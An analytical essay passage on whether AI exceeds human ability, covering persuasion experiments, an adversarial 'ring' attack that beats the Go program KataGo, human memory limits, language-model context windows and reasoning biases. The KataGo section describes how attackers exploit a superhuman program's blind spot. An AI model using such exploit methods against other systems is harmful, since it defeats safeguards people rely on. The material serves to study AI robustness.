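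### Persuasion against champions and canvassers

The evidence on persuasion is much more recent and includes much stronger human competitors. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. They randomly paired participants with an AI or a human persuader for a typed conversation, without telling them which they had. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

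The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
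| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All five leads are too large to be chance. The lead over the debaters, for example, has a 95% interval from 3.1 to 6.1 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for individuals who might have beaten the AI. Among 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two experiments, the highest was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. The method behind these estimates pulls each person's result towards the group average, which could hide an outstanding persuader. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 were significantly above the AI, but chance alone would produce about 16, so the search did not find an outstanding persuader, though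 one may exist.

During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written instead. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their effect on opinion rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies made far more difference. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted the effect on opinion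 very well, better than the number of accurate claims did.

The machine apparently had more to say in the time available but was no better at choosing what to say. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about tools can partly explain this kind of headroom. The platform blocked copying and pasting, and people couldn't type while waiting for an answer. A canvasser who could paste in prepared facts would be less limited by typing speed. The prediction allows simple tools like this, but nobody tested one.

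In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the same charity. After the conversation, each participant could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

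*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats both of their predictions as falsified or soon to be, which is premature for persuasion. People lose nothing by changing an opinion about policy, and the participants who gave money lost at most a pound, to a cause that many people support without prompting. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to similar evidence, an earlier study that counted giving up a £20 bonus to charity as a test of dangerous persuasion. Testing their prediction would require persuading people to do something they would regret, such as handing over savings to a fraudster, which would be hard to do ethically.

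The results count against the reason for the prediction, which was that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion. A machine tripled the canvassers' effect, so the limit for typed conversations with strangers is well above what these professionals achieved. The limit may be quite different for people who know each other or who talk face to face, since the experiments covered neither.

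The lead also shrank with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI 1.5 points ahead. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The AI's lead could therefore help a campaign that needs votes next week much more than one trying to change minds permanently.

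### Leads that depend on the opponent

A machine's lead may not hold over time or against an opponent who looks for its weaknesses. Machines seemed to have surpassed humans at the board game Go in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Go players place black and white stones on a grid, surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them completely. KataGo, a program anyone can download for free, is now far stronger than any professional in normal play.

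In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until the ring could no longer be saved.

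Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo. The attack also worked on other leading Go programs that its inventors had not trained against.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence in 2024, along with two of their own. They repeatedly trained KataGo against new attackers and, separately, replaced its neural network with one of a different design. All three defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91% of their games against the first, 81% against the second and 78% against the third. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring.

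These results make a single ranking impossible. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. Elo ratings place all players on a single scale of strength, so KataGo's rating predicts its results against ordinary opponents but not against the attacking program.

*At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”*, a forum discussion, draws a useful distinction between cases where someone is trying to make the machine fail and cases where nobody is. If nobody is, a machine that wins 95% of the time where the best human wins 90% can reasonably be called "superhuman". If someone is, it matters which situations the machine loses in, because an opponent may be able to steer every game into them. The discussion gives the example of AlphaStar, a program for the computer game StarCraft II, which beat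 a top professional but, according to one contributor, lost reliably to tactics designed for use against machines.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to KataGo, because its attackers could play a huge number of games against a copy that never learned from defeat. Nobody has been able to do this to Lee Sedol, and he may have had blind spots too. But a professional who lost a ring of stones in this way would be on guard in the next game, whereas KataGo would make the same mistake until somebody retrained it. The ability to recover is part of human performance, and a test of unconnected games doesn't measure it.

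"Superhuman on average" therefore describes KataGo accurately, and may be all that a player looking for a practice partner needs to know. A bank choosing a fraud-detection program needs to know more than its average performance, because fraudsters will keep trying until they find a method that works and then reuse it. For such uses, a claim of superhuman performance should be based on tests in which skilled people or other programs have had time to search for failures.

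### A human baseline that moves

The headroom above the best humans can also shrink because people improve. Go professionals now study with programs that play better than they do, so a comparison with the professionals of 2015 may understate what today's professionals can do.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the move actually played and after the move that KataGo preferred. The quality of the human move is

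100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move),

with both rates in percent. If KataGo's choice would have given a 52% chance of winning and the human's gave 49%, the move scores 97. This is a measure of error per move, though the standard is a superhuman program and not perfect play.

The average quality of human Go moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the public release of strong programs in 2017. Players also began departing from known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues compared the first move in each game that created a sequence not seen in earlier games with all the other moves. The new moves improved by about 1.11 points and the others by about 0.60. This reduced the average gap between them, with new moves going from 0.61 points worse than the rest before the programs arrived to 0.09 points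 worse afterwards.

The data show that professional Go players' moves improved on average, but not that an ordinary professional could now beat Lee Sedol at his best. The essayist Karlsson at first took a graph of the results to mean that the weakest professionals were now better than the strongest of the past. Karlsson corrected the post after the writer Gwern pointed out that the narrow band on the graph showed the uncertainty around the average, not the spread of players.

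tuesdaybornwhale, in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player's response, argues that the same data show very little effect on human ability. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, and a typical game lasts about 240. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, had used a similar measure, and according to the critic they found no improvement after move 60. The critic says that players usually make only five to ten real decisions before then, because they know so many of the standard patterns by heart. On this reading, professionals have memorised better openings from the machine and play the rest of the game no better than before.

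Shin and colleagues had tried to rule out memorisation. They removed the human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, and the rest still showed the improvement. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred move also improved. Move quality rose between moves 21 and 50 as well, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game, so players could hardly have memorised the whole position.

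The critic replies that Go players learn local patterns for the corners and sides rather than memorising whole positions. Early in the game, these areas have little effect on one another. In one of the critic's own games, the full position was new from move 7, yet both players already knew every move up to move 36 from its local pattern. Players also know several good alternatives to the machine's first choice. This objection seems right, and it weakens each of the tests above, because a "new" position may consist entirely of familiar parts.

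The critic also objects to the use of win rates. On an empty board, the critic's computer gives White a 60% chance of winning with 7.5 points of compensation for moving second, and 44% with 6.5, so a single point is worth about 16 percentage points at the start. Later, when one side is far ahead, a mistake of the same size may barely change the win rate. The critic accepts that comparing moves from the same stage of the game is fairly safe. But the critic also says there was no improvement after move 60, and if win rates become less sensitive as games are decided, they could miss a real improvement there.

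These figures also allow a rough estimate of the early improvement. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 percentage points in win rate per move would total about 18 percentage points against an opponent who had not improved, if the gains could simply be added. By the critic's figures, that is equivalent to little more than one point of territory. That could decide a close game between professionals, but it would make no difference against KataGo.

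A better opening counts towards the human baseline whether players understood the new moves or memorised them. Understanding matters for how far the improvement can spread, because a memorised pattern helps only where it applies, while a player who had learned a general principle should also play better in the middle of the game. AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*, which summarises a 2026 feature in MIT Technology Review, says that professionals now train by copying the machine's moves as closely as they can and that their openings have become more alike. That fits the critic's account better than the idea of a burst of human creativity.

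Researchers could settle much of the disagreement with existing game records. KataGo estimates the margin of victory as well as the chance of winning, so they could use it to compare how many points professionals lost per move after move 60 in games from before 2016 and in recent ones. They would need to match positions for difficulty, since players who open better may reach closer and more complicated middle games.

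## What the limits of human memory show

The comparisons so far all needed a test that people and machines could both take. Some arguments for superhuman machines start from a human weakness instead, such as memory. One such argument is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once while a computer can keep millions, so the computer should find connections that no person can. Noah Smith comes close to this argument in *Superintelligence is already here, today*. He suggests that AI's biggest gains over human brains may always come from things computers could do before 2022, including the ability "to hold vast amounts of information in working memory".

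Working memory is the information a person can hold and manipulate at one time. It is separate from what a person has learned over a lifetime, which is vastly larger. Psychologists have good evidence that working memory is small. But the argument also requires two claims that are much harder to establish: that some insights need more working memory than people have, and that the machine's store does the same job as human working memory.

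### From seven items to four

The popular figure for the capacity of human memory is seven items. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed two kinds of experiment in which numbers close to seven kept appearing.

In one kind of experiment, listeners heard a tone and had to identify it by its number in a set. They never confused two or three tones, but with five or more they often made mistakes. Miller expressed their performance in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so a choice among N equally likely options takes log₂N bits. As the set of tones grew, the information in the listeners' answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying about six tones without error. In similar tests, people could distinguish about four strengths of salt solution and 10 to 15 positions of a pointer.

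These limits apply to things that differ in only one way. When tones varied in six ways at once, including pitch, loudness and location, listeners could distinguish about 150 kinds. Faces and words differ in many ways, which may be why people can recognise thousands of them.

In the other kind of experiment, people heard a list and repeated it. Miller had expected memory to hold a fixed amount of information. Seven decimal digits contain about 23 bits, so people should have managed 23 binary digits (zeros and ones) but only two or three words drawn from a list of 1,000. The spans he reports, mostly from experiments by J. R. M. Hayes, look quite different:

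| Material | Bits per item | Items recalled | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | 1 | about 9 | 9 |
| Decimal digits | 3.3 | about 7 | 23 |
| One-syllable words from a list of 1,000 | 10 | about 5 | 50 |

The total information rises more than fivefold while the number of items falls by less than half. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly fixed number of items, which he called chunks, almost regardless of how much information each one contains. He suspected that the appearance of seven in both kinds of experiment was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence", so he doubted the single fixed limit of seven on human thought that some people cite him for.

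Seven is probably also too high. Someone who hears a phone number can repeat it silently or split it into groups, and both tricks raise the score. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, therefore looked for experiments that prevented them. Some briefly showed more items than anyone had time to group. Others kept people from rehearsing the list by having them repeat a single word while it appeared. Still others measured the number of items at which answers suddenly became slower or less accurate. The limit averaged about four chunks across these experiments. A later summary, *The Magical Mystery Four*, gives three to five meaningful items for young adults.

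Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. His example is the twelve-letter string "fbicbsibmirs". An American who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in it has only four things to remember.

The definition makes the limit hard to test, because researchers have to know what counts as one chunk for each person. If somebody recalls eight items, a defender of the limit can always say that the person grouped them in pairs. Cowan acknowledges that few studies measured chunks directly, so he relies on designs that should prevent grouping and on the similar results that many of them give. He also lists seven competing views. One is that people forget items because memories fade with time, rather than because storage is full, and another is that each kind of material has its own limit.

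The dispute hardly affects the argument about machines. Whether the human limit is four items or seven, a system that could really hold a hundred unrelated items in mind would far exceed any ordinary person.

### Four variables at once

A study of reasoning is more relevant to the argument than list recall, which is not much like having an insight. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. For example, if a fertiliser helps wheat in wet soil and harms it in dry soil, that is a two-way interaction. If the pattern reverses in the shade, the interaction is three-way, and describing it correctly requires considering fertiliser, water and light together.

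People were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Halford and colleagues concluded that a structure defined on four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

Miller's warning about matching numbers also applies to this four and Cowan's, because Cowan's is the number of items people can hold and this one is the number of variables they can relate. Cowan cites earlier work by Halford among the sources for the view that storage and processing have separate limits.

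The University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, warned that overloaded workers may simplify a task by leaving out some factors, and so make the wrong decision. The risk is greatest under time pressure or in unusual combinations of circumstances. A machine that handled five or six variables correctly would have an advantage over a person in that position.

Halford and colleagues chose problems that are hard to split into smaller ones, because otherwise they could not have found the limit. Many real problems can be split, and even a five-way interaction can be split with a pencil. If each variable has two settings, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, each with an average result. Subtracting these in pairs across the first variable leaves 16 differences. Repeating this for the other four variables leaves 8, then 4, then 2, and finally one number, which measures the five-way interaction.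 The calculation takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers.

Someone who does this may never feel they grasp all five variables at once, but they will know whether the interaction exists and how large it is, which is also what a machine would have found.

### Ten bits a second

A more recent estimate makes people look even more limited. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Their main example is a fast typist who produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. With five characters to a word and about one bit per character, the rate is

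2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

A character of English carries little information because the letters before it make it easy to guess. A typist's information rate does not include how hard the typist hits each key because, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the rate counts only differences that change the outcome of the task.

Zheng and Meister found similar rates in tasks that don't depend on fast fingers. The speedcuber Tommy Cherry inspected a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards reached 17.7 bits per second, and another who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes reached 4.9. The light-sensitive cells in one eye, by contrast, can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

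These are mostly records or the results of unusually skilled people. The New York Times (2024) reports that the 168,000 volunteers in the typing study averaged 51 words a minute, which by the same formula is only about 4 bits per second. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) uses a different task, which varied how uncertain a display was and how long people saw it, and estimates the capacity for selecting and prioritising information at 3 to 4 bits per second.

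Other rates in Zheng and Meister's table are much higher: 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. They treat differences of this size as minor because they want to explain a hundred-million-fold gap between the senses and behaviour. In a comparison between a person and a machine, a factor of five could decide the result.

Some of the variation comes from what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) reports about 39 bits per second for speech at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words, although the speaker is doing the same thing in both cases.

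The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give a "vastly higher" figure. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the subject, offers a number. Describing the posture of 14 groups of joints, with ten positions each and ten updates a second, takes

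14 × log₂10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

This treats every joint as moving independently and unpredictably, which real joints don't do, so it overstates how much control a posture needs. Sauerbrei accepted the low estimate for conscious tasks and memories, and the argument about insight depends on those.

Another objection is that people may not process information at a single rate. The idea of a constant rate goes back to the 1950s, when Hick found that people's reaction times rose in line with the logarithm of the number of options, so that the bits gained per second stayed the same. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* argues that simple choices are a poor guide and that researchers should measure how fast people process surprises while they follow a moving target. On that measure, the rate rose as the task got harder. If so, people doing an easy task may be working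 below their capacity.

Even if the figure of 10 bits per second is correct, it measures only people's output, so it can't show how much thinking they do. A mathematician who works for a year and then announces that a conjecture is true has produced one bit, if both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. Zheng and Meister note that a single neuron can transmit about as much information as the whole person, and that nobody knows why the brain needs billions of neurons for so little output.

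The same formula overrates machines. A program that prints 100 words of ordinary English a second scores 500 bits per second, 50 times the fast typist's rate, even if the text is fluent nonsense.

### Larger chunks

If memory holds a fixed number of chunks, people can hold more by making each chunk larger. Miller describes an experiment by the psychologist Sidney Smith that shows how. Take the 18 binary digits

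101000100111001110.

Almost nobody can repeat the 18 binary digits 101000100111001110 after one hearing. But there are only eight possible groups of three binary digits, so each group can have a number from 0 to 7. The sequence then becomes 5, 0, 4, 7, 1, 6, which most people can remember and translate back.

Sidney Smith taught schemes of this kind to 20 people for five or ten minutes. Every scheme increased their spans for binary digits, but by less than he had hoped. Miller's explanation is that translating has to become almost automatic, or a person loses part of the next group while working on the last one. Smith then practiced until his own translating was almost automatic. He could already remember 12 digits from 0 to 7, so by translating each group of three binary digits into one of these, he could repeat 36 binary digits. With larger groups he reached about 40.

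In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported a much larger gain from much more practice. Over more than 230 hours, a student with an ordinary memory increased his span from about seven decimal digits to 79. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of three or four digits as running times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. He then combined these into larger groups. When the researchers gave him letters instead of digits, his span fell back to about six.

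The student's basic memory capacity had apparently not changed, since a larger capacity should have helped him with letters too. He had built a system for remembering digits that drew on his long-term knowledge of running. Treating his span before the training as the limit for people like him would have been wrong by a factor of eleven, since he eventually reached 79 digits.

Training in a subject has a similar effect on thought. A physics student may have to keep track of a mass, a spring, a force and a direction, while a physicist sees one familiar system and has room left for the rest of the problem. So we can infer little about how complicated a thought can be from the number of chunks until we know what they contain.

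People have to learn chunks before they can use them, though. The parts of a new problem may have no familiar grouping, and then the limit of about four applies in full. The memory argument is strongest for such problems, because a machine with a larger store could find a pattern among unfamiliar parts before any person had learned to see them as a unit. People might still learn the unit afterwards, as they learn a new theorem or a new opening in Go. Whether some ideas would stay out of reach even then is a separate question.

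### Paper, programs and other people

Writing helps with the 31 subtractions because each intermediate result goes on the page, so the person has to keep only the current step in mind. Long multiplication works the same way, and depends on good notation as well as paper. Few people can multiply 4,827 by 639 in their heads, but most schoolchildren can do it in columns, where no step is harder than multiplying two single digits and adding a carry.

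Noah Smith gives the proof of the four-colour theorem as an example of a mental task that humans couldn't do. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians worked out that they could prove it by checking a very large number of cases, far too many to record on paper, and in the 1970s a computer checked them. The proof is equally an example of people reaching a result that would never fit into anyone's working memory, because they broke it into pieces and built a machine to handle them.

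Groups of people divide problems too. Engineers can build an airliner together even though none of them has the whole design in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that tools and institutions make up most of human ability is especially convincing for memory, because people have handed over storing information to them more completely than any other part of thinking.

Outside storage is slower than memory, and it helps only once somebody knows what to write down. With 100 variables there are about 75 million possible sets of five, too many for anyone to do 31 subtractions for each by hand. A researcher can write a program to search them all. But some connections are hard to search for because nobody has thought to look, and a person can notice one by chance only if they have come across both of the things it connects.

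A well-known case from medicine shows that working memory may not be the obstacle even then. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson pointed out that one set of papers described changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, and another reported that fish oil had the opposite effects. The two sets rarely cited each other. The idea that fish oil might help has only three parts (the oil, the blood and the disorder), so anyone could easily keep it in mind. It had gone unnoticed because hardly anyone had read both sets of papers.

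A machine that has read everything would have a large advantage in finding such links even if it could consider only four things at a time, because the advantage comes from the breadth of its reading.

### A chimpanzee and some students

Noah Smith also writes that chimpanzees have better working memory than people. The claim goes back to a 2007 experiment by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa at Kyoto University. Numerals appeared at scattered positions on a touchscreen, and then white squares covered them. The chimpanzee or person had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. When five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu was right about 80% of the time, and university students about 40%.

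Ayumu had practised similar tasks at length, unlike the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that people who practised the test matched his accuracy. In 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two students substantially outperformed him after enough practice.

The original result was correct for the people and conditions in the experiment, but writers misleadingly generalized it to chimpanzees and humans as species. Ayumu was the best of the chimpanzees tested, and his mother did much worse than he did at the shortest exposures. He was also highly trained, while the students he was compared with were typical and untrained. The later studies show that some humans can do what Ayumu did, which refutes the claim that this kind of memory is beyond us, but they tested too few people to establish which species is better on average.

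Inoue and Matsuzawa suggested that Ayumu might have something like a photographic memory, which some people also claim to have. Zheng and Meister think the evidence for it in humans is weak. People with such a memory should win every memory contest, yet the champions take in information at ordinary rates. Zheng and Meister also discuss a 1970 report of a person who could memorise a pattern of 10,000 random dots well enough to combine it with another pattern on a later day. This would require taking in roughly 100 bits per second, and no supporting studies have appeared since.

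The chimpanzee case is a reason for caution when comparing people with machines, because practice is even harder to equalise between them. Researchers can give students a few weeks with a touchscreen, but nothing like the training a language model receives.

### What a language model holds in mind

Language models have no store that clearly corresponds to working memory. The nearest thing seems to be the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. The largest windows now hold a million tokens or more, enough for several novels. A person who hears a list of unrelated words can repeat about five. Comparing these two numbers directly makes the model's memory look many thousands of times larger.

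Comparing a model's context window with human memory is unfair to people, because the model can still use the text while it writes its answer, like a person answering with a book open. Cowan excludes experiments in which the items remain visible during recall, since people can look again and refresh their memory. By that rule, an ordinary question about a document in the context window does not test memory capacity.

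The same problem affects the n-back task, a common test in which people see a series of items and say whether each one matches the item n places earlier. Cowan notes that people find the task hard even when n is 3, because they must keep updating what they remember. A model that can look back over the whole series is doing a different task.

Jen-tse Huang and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in 2025. They asked models to think of a number without writing it down, and then asked whether it was a particular number. If a model has settled on a number from 1 to 10, its chances of answering "yes" to each of the ten should add up to 100%. The models' chances did not, which suggests that they had not kept any number in mind. A person playing Twenty Questions keeps an answer in mind without effort. The result matters less for models that can make private notes before they answer, if the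 software lets them keep the notes.

Having the text available also doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. In 2025, Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called NoLiMa, which hides one relevant sentence in a long text and asks a question that shares almost no words with it. For example, the sentence might say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o was right 99.3% of the time with short texts and 69.7% of the time with texts of 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its context window. At that length, most of the other models scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts.

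Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Sun found in the same year that length was not the only cause. They gave models a stream of updates that repeatedly changed the value attached to each label, then asked for the latest values. Although the right answers came just before the question, accuracy fell steadily towards zero as the number of outdated values grew. Psychologists call this proactive interference. It affects people too, for example when an old phone number makes a new one harder to remember.

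Models have improved a lot since these tests, so the percentages are out of date. They are also hard to compare with human performance. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than an hour and a half to read the 32,000-token text, and might well forget the crucial sentence. A model that scores 69.7% uses its context window poorly, but it could still score higher than most readers.

The distinction still matters for much stronger systems. On ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, GPT-6 Astra did far better with the harness that preserved its reasoning and summarised long records than with the one that kept only its notes. Summarising resembles what Miller describes people doing when they rephrase a story in their own words to remember it, which leaves them with fewer pieces that each contain more information. But the better harness also preserved the reasoning, so we can't tell from this result how much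 the summaries contributed.

### What a small memory implies

Some conclusions follow from the limits alone. A machine that stores a list exactly will beat an unaided person at repeating it. The limits on speed also support Noah Smith's claim about reading. Suppose a field has 100,000 papers of 5,000 words each. At 250 words a minute, reading them all would take about 33,000 hours, or almost 17 years of full-time work, so nobody can do it in a few minutes or even several years.

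To conclude that a machine can understand something that people can't, somebody would also have to show that people can't group the problem into larger chunks, work through it step by step on paper, divide it among themselves or write a program for it. No experiment described above shows this for any problem. Halford and colleagues come closest, but the interactions that were too hard for their participants can be worked out by repeated subtraction.

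When people have no time to work around the limits of their memory, the relevant human baseline is close to the unaided limit. For example, a controller in a failing power station may have two minutes to respond to five interacting faults, with no chance to learn new chunks or draw up a table. A machine that could relate all five faults might find the right response when no person in the room could. We would need evidence that the machine can use the information, since a large context window doesn't guarantee that.

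A larger memory also doesn't imply better judgement. The student who learned to repeat 79 digits had no apparent advantage at anything except remembering digits. A machine's larger memory is a reason to test whether it reasons better than people do about problems with many parts. The people in the test would need pencil and paper, and enough time to use them.

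## What human reasoning errors show

Another argument from human weakness is about reasoning rather than memory. Psychologists have found that people misjudge probabilities and misapply logic, and that different people often make the same mistakes. When human judgement departs systematically from a stated standard of correct reasoning, they call it a cognitive bias. A machine can follow the rules of logic and probability exactly, so a machine without human biases should be superhuman.

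The evidence for some of these errors is very good. But the conclusion also depends on which standard people fall short of, how well they do with a pencil and some training, and whether real machines share these biases.

### The standard behind the word "error"

An answer can be an error only if some other answer is correct. In this research the correct answer usually comes from an idealised reasoner, whose beliefs never contradict one another and whose degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability. It chooses the option with the highest expected utility,

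expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …,

where each p is the probability of a possible outcome and each u is how much the reasoner values that outcome. If a ticket gives a 10% chance of a prize worth 50 to the reasoner and otherwise nothing, its expected utility is 5. The reasoner would give up something worth 4 for the ticket, but not something worth 6.

These rules require judgements to be consistent with one another, but many different sets of judgements meet that requirement. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people with different knowledge may assign different probabilities to the same event, so no single value is correct for everyone. Someone who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 90% and the chance of rain with thunder at 80% breaks no law of probability, even if every forecast is for dry weather. A machine's probabilities could likewise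 be perfectly consistent and still be less accurate than a farmer's predictions.

Inconsistency is still a fault. In 1981 the same two psychologists asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group read that the safer programme would save 200 people, and 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. Another group read that 400 people would die under the same programme, and only 22% chose it. Either choice is defensible, but the two versions describe the same outcomes, so an idealised reasoner would choose the same way in both. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known experiments with more than 6,000 people, found the effect again, though it was smaller.

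### Linda the bank teller

The best-known error in judging probability involves a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked participants whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, or to be both a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

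Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first. In general,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Most people break this rule, and psychologists call the mistake the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman explain it by representativeness. People judge how well Linda resembles the typical member of each group and give that as their answer about probability. They tried several ways of making the rule easier to see:

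| Task | People | Judged "feminist bank teller" more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each statement | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate them, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate the probability of each statement | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

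The two groups that did the same rating task differed by 46 percentage points, so statistical training helps a great deal when the two statements appear side by side. It made no difference when they were part of a list of eight statements about Linda. Of 32 doctoral students in decision science, 85% ranked "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" in that list.

Knowledge of the subject did not protect people either. More than 100 hospital doctors ranked possible symptoms of patients with particular conditions, such as a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91% ranked a typical symptom together with an unusual one, such as partial paralysis, as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. When the researchers asked 62 of the doctors, 60 said they had not taken "partial paralysis" to mean partial paralysis and no other symptom, a reading that could have explained the ranking.

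Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig have long argued that much of the effect comes from language. "Probable" can mean plausible in ordinary English, and "bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone who is either. Hertwig and Kahneman ran joint experiments on this in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and got mixed results.

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the joint experiment with 1,032 people. Each person estimated how many out of 100 women like Linda fit a single description. The average was 9.9 for "bank tellers" and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists". It was 19.6 for "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read as "bank tellers or feminists". So the ambiguity of "and" does not explain the result.

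A similar question about James, a rebellious man from a bohemian family, showed no such effect. People estimated that 18.4 out of 100 men like him were Republicans and 15.2 were Republicans and artists, though being an artist suits his description. Representativeness predicts an error here too, so the theory is incomplete even though the Linda result is solid. Nobody estimated both the single category and the combined one, so the contradiction is only between group averages, which limits what Chandrashekar and colleagues can conclude about individuals.

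### Four cards

Peter Wason's selection task tests logic. Four cards show D, K, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver has to decide which cards to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other.

Only a D without a 3 could break the rule. The D card might have a number other than 3 on its back, and the 7 card might have a D, so those are the two to turn. The 3 card can't break the rule, because the rule allows any letter on its back. *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem* (Wason and Shapiro, 1971) pooled four earlier experiments with 128 students and found that only five had chosen the two correct cards. The usual choices were D and 3, or D alone. Explaining the answer did not always help. Nautilus quotes one participant who was "very unhappy" about the original choice but would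 have made it again.

Wason and Shapiro then gave 16 students a rule about journeys, such as "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car", with cards reading Manchester, Leeds, Car and Train. Ten chose the correct cards, Manchester and Train, compared with two of the 16 students whose cards showed letters and numbers. The two problems have the same logic, so the students who failed the abstract version can't simply have lacked the ability to reason about "if".

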